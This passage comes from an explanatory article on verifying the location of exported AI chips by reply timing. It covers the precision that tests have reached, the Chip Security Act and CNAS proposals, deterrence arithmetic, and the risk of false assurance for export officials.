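| Is a chip in Kuala Lumpur outside China? | About 1,900 km | In the American test, about 80% of devices had an uncertainty under 1,000 km with 22 landmarks, and about 95% with 450 |
| Is a chip in Gdańsk outside Russia? | About 65 km | The median uncertainty in the American test was just over 100 km |
| Is a chip in central Singapore, not Johor Bahru in Malaysia? | About 25 km | Slightly beyond CSET's best case |
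| Is a chip in the data center named on its license? | 1 km or less | No test has come close |

Only the China question looks answerable for most chips now, and the tests of it did not use signed replies from GPUs. Timing is the obstacle to answering the question about a named data center. Light in a vacuum takes only 6.7 microseconds to cover 1 km and return, while submitting a small job to an eight-GPU server can take 31 microseconds. Ordinary variation in the server's delay could therefore hide the difference between two buildings.

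Comparing a chip's replies over time may reveal a move that a single reply cannot. If its fastest reply has taken 4.0 milliseconds for a year and now takes 4.3, the chip may have moved about 30 km farther away along the fiber, or its provider may have changed the route. Reply times from other chips at the same site could show which is more likely. The comparison works only if the chip's signing time is steady, which nobody has publicly measured.

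The Chip Security Act deals mainly with which country a chip is in. The clause Rehman quotes concerns chips illegally diverted "to destinations of concern." The central body that CSET proposes would need more precise locations, since it would report any chip outside its intended location. Timing could show that a chip had gone from Malaysia to Japan, but probably not that it had gone across town to an unapproved buyer.

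The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, has recommended software that would let owners prove their chips are not in China. This puts the burden of proof on the owner, so a late or missing reply means only that the owner has not yet met it. An official could then hold up the next license without accusing anyone of smuggling. Honest owners with poor connections would still face delays, but they would have a reason to ask for a closer landmark or an inspection.

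### Deterrence and false assurance

AI Frontiers argues that a check with known weaknesses can still give BIS an early signal and raise a smuggler's risk of getting caught. Avellar and Grunewald likewise say a method can be worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive. Hoefer instead predicts "regulatory theater" that would burden honest companies more than smugglers.

The final user of a smuggled chip risks almost nothing by not replying. The registered owner in Malaysia or Singapore bears the risk, because it has to explain where the chip went. The check should therefore deter resellers and cloud companies that want to buy again, but it should have much less effect on a shell company set up for one purchase.

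How much the check deters smugglers also depends on what the agency does after a flag. If the check flags 70% of diverted chips, the agency investigates half of those flags, and 30% of the investigations end in a penalty, a smuggler faces about a 10% chance of punishment for each batch. If the agency can investigate only one flag in ten, the chance falls to about 2%, and better landmarks could raise it to no more than 3%. BIS is short of staff and money, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would fully close the gap. Hoefer's prediction is most likely to come true if Congress pays for the checks but not for the investigators.

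False assurance could do more damage if officials let the checks influence how many chips they allow abroad, as CAIS Action Fund hopes they will. Suppose the checks cut the share of chips diverted from 1% to 0.5%. If exports stay at 100,000 chips, smugglers get 500 instead of 1,000. If officials respond by approving 300,000, smugglers get 1,500. The larger sales might still be worth it to the United States for other reasons, but the checks would not have reduced smuggling.

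An agency could guard against this by inspecting a random sample of unflagged chips. In the first example, about 0.3% of unflagged chips were diverted, so inspectors who looked for 1,000 of them would expect to find about three missing. If they found 30 missing, the agency would know that smugglers were beating the check far more often than it had assumed, and it could slow approvals before more chips went abroad.
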